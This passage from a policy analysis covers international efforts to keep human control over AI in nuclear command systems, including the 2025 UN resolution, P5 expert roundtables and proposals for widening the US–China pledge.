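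India and Pakistan have agreements to notify each other of ballistic missile tests and of accidents involving nuclear weapons. In March 2022 India fired an unarmed BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan by mistake and took two days to explain publicly. Pakistan asked why India had not informed it immediately. Neither agreement clearly covered a stray cruise missile, so extending them to accidental launches of any missile would be a useful first step.

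There is little public evidence of a joint India–Pakistan expert dialogue devoted to AI in nuclear command. Most of the work Su and colleagues cite comes from specialists writing separately in each country. In 2023, for example, the retired Indian general Prakash Menon urged India to declare that AI would never launch nuclear weapons autonomously. India's statement two years later came close to this, though nobody has shown that Menon influenced it. The Ottawa Dialogue, which Peter Jones runs for retired Indian and Pakistani officials and officers, would be a natural place for joint talks. They could start with the 30-second problem, a shared problem that neither country can solve alone.

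### What the wider forums have produced

Officials from the P5 have met regularly since 2009. They wrote a joint nuclear glossary, and in January 2022 their leaders declared that a nuclear war cannot be won. The P5 have not published a joint commitment on AI. The 2026 NPT review conference ended without an outcome document, so it produced no agreed language on AI either.

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have more participants and looser rules. The Netherlands hosted the first in 2023 and South Korea the second, which produced the 2024 blueprint. The organisers postponed the third, according to SIPRI's 2026 yearbook, and Spain hosted it in February 2026. Neither the United States nor China endorsed its declaration. Endorsement is voluntary, so one opponent cannot block the other states, but the states that matter most can stay out.

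The General Assembly has gone furthest on paper. Mexico proposed the resolution, which passed on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The text, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), has four operative paragraphs:

- It demands that "human control and oversight" continue over nuclear command, control and communications systems, with or without AI.
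- It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming this, to put them into practice and, where security allows, to report on them voluntarily.
- It calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures in existing disarmament forums.
- It puts the subject on the provisional agenda for the session that began in September 2026.

The first paragraph is much wider than the Lima statement because it covers the whole command system, not just the decision. But it does not define control or oversight. Switzerland voted for the resolution but complained that it neglected the particular problems of human control over nuclear weapons and said too little about how the follow-up should work. The second paragraph's request for published policies is addressed to "nuclear-weapon states", which usually means the five that the NPT recognises, so India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea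 could say that it does not apply to them.

The preamble mentions both the Lima statement and the 2022 wording, but it attributes the 2022 wording only to France and the United Kingdom, even though the United States also signed that paper. Negotiators should ask whether the Trump administration still accepts the pledge, though the omission doesn't prove that Washington has abandoned it.

None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for the resolution. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* lists the eight states that opposed it in the earlier committee vote: Argentina, Burundi, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Mennesson and Harjani report that the three Western nuclear powers objected because the text ignored AI's potential benefits for nuclear command, and that China made a similar argument. India agreed that AI could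 improve these systems and added that states did not yet have a shared understanding of the concepts. Japan, which has no nuclear weapons but relies on American protection, abstained because it wanted more balance between risks and opportunities.

The objection about benefits is partly reasonable, because the resolution praises AI only as an aid to disarmament, for instance in verification, although better warning software could also give leaders more time. But the resolution does not ban AI from nuclear command, and a government could support human control while using such software. The Western powers had already promised something very similar in 2022. They more likely voted as they did because they did not want the General Assembly to set expectations for their nuclear forces.

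A companion resolution on military AI in general passed by 167 votes to 5. Britain, France and China did not vote against it, but the United States did, although it had supported a similar text in 2024. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the United States said the text could lead to centralised global control of the technology. The United States therefore currently objects to UN discussion of military AI in general, while Britain and France seem to object mainly when the discussion includes nuclear weapons.

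*The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation, calls the nuclear resolution a cautious step limited by rivalry and uneven commitments. The resolution has at least kept the subject under discussion. On 4 December 2026, at the end of the first review conference of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, the 75 states committed to the treaty called on every nuclear-armed state to keep its weapons under human control. Lederer's *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* (2026) reports that none of the nine nuclear-armed states attended.

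### The P5 expert roundtables

While officials made little progress, experts from all five NPT nuclear powers discussed the subject in some detail. The Strategic Foresight Group, an Indian think tank, and the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, a Swiss foundation, ran these discussions from 2022 to 2024. The Future of Life Institute and Normandy for Peace, an initiative of the French region, supported them. The organisers held four roundtables in person and several conferences online, and consulted the five countries' disarmament ambassadors separately.

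The last roundtable took place in Geneva on 4–6 December 2024, less than three weeks after the Lima statement. The participants were political leaders, military officials, strategists and AI specialists. If the military officials were still serving, the meeting was closer to track 1.5 than to track 2. The Strategic Foresight Group's *Roundtable on AI-NC3 Interface* (2024) sets out three principles the participants discussed.

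The first was human control of all nuclear decisions, including the assessment of output from decision-support software. Where a government uses probabilistic AI to detect threats, people should have another source to compare it with. The second was explainability, meaning operators should understand how an algorithm works and why it reached its conclusion. The third was compliance with international humanitarian law, the rules that limit how states fight wars.

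The comparison rule is the most valuable of these proposals because it specifies a function and what people need to perform it, without revealing anything about anyone's sensors. It would be stronger if it also required the second source to be independent. Requiring explainability is harder, because a strict version would exclude most modern AI models from warning systems. Some participants might have welcomed that, but governments that want to use such models would probably reject the strict version or accept a superficial explanation.

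The experts regarded transparency as ideal but thought it would need verification measures that seemed impractical in the short term. They also identified voluntary steps for each country to take at home and joint measures for the P5 to agree on. Because the published summary is short and the organisers wrote it, readers cannot tell from it how firmly the Russian and Chinese participants supported each point.

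The roundtables had an advantage over the US–China dialogues because Russians took part. They also reached officials in all five countries through the ambassadors. There is no public evidence that any government adopted the principles. But Russia later argued that nuclear-weapon states should discuss AI among themselves first, so the others could propose the comparison rule at the next P5 meeting, where Russia could not make the same objection.

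### Does human control make the weapons look acceptable?

Some states without nuclear weapons fear that promises of human control make nuclear use seem acceptable. New Zealand made a similar point about a different resolution at the November 2025 meeting, objecting that the phrase "irresponsible nuclear rhetoric" suggests some nuclear rhetoric is responsible. The title of the 2022 Western paper, which includes the phrase "responsible practices", is open to the same criticism.

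Some states also fear that safer command systems will become an excuse for keeping the weapons. Egypt voted for Mexico's resolution but regretted that the drafters had weakened its support for disarmament and that the nuclear powers still did not support the resolution. Iran also voted in favour and warned that reducing risk cannot replace disarmament.

Supporters reply that an accidental launch would kill people in countries that reject nuclear weapons as well as in those that own them. The resolution's wording also meets part of the complaint, since three of its four operative paragraphs apply "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons". Zimbabwe said it supported the text "not as a license" for nuclear use but as a demand for human control until the weapons are gone.

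The states that have banned nuclear weapons for themselves called for human control in December 2026. They have the least reason to make these weapons respectable, so their appeal is strong evidence that states can support human control and still oppose nuclear weapons. The complaint that calls for human control legitimize nuclear weapons applies more strongly to texts that nuclear powers write alone. France, the United Kingdom and the United States said in France's *Explanation of vote* (2025) that they share the ultimate goal of a world without nuclear weapons, so they could easily add the phrase about elimination to their own pledge.

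### Three ways to widen the commitment

The United States and China could invite other states to repeat the Lima sentence, the P5 could negotiate a joint statement, or the United Nations could develop its resolution further.

| Route | Speed | Detail | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the US–China statement | Fast for willing states, which can join one at a time | Low, unless Washington and Beijing first agree on more | Weak among states that had no part in writing it |
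| P5 statement | Slow, because any of the five can block it | Potentially high, since all five have similar systems to discuss | Better with Russia, but it excludes four nuclear-armed states |
| UN process | Fast for a resolution, slow to change what nuclear powers do | Broad but undefined | Highest, because every state has a vote |

The best first step is to extend the sentence on human control that Washington and Beijing agreed in Lima to other governments. The UN resolution has already urged them to make similar declarations, and each could do so without waiting for the rest. India would only have to put its 2025 statement in a formal document, and Russia could add a line about machines to the passage on the president in its doctrine. Moscow might refuse to adopt wording from Washington and Beijing, but it could use its own, provided that it clearly ruled out an automated decision.

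Separate declarations would let each government interpret human control as it liked. The P5 could do better by agreeing on a shared interpretation, and even slow talks could be worthwhile. Perry World House argues that militaries adopt AI far more slowly than companies develop it, so an agreement reached now would cover systems that will be changing for years. Meanwhile, the UN could ask governments to report each year on how they apply the principle, and its members could press the four nuclear-armed states outside the P5 to report as well.
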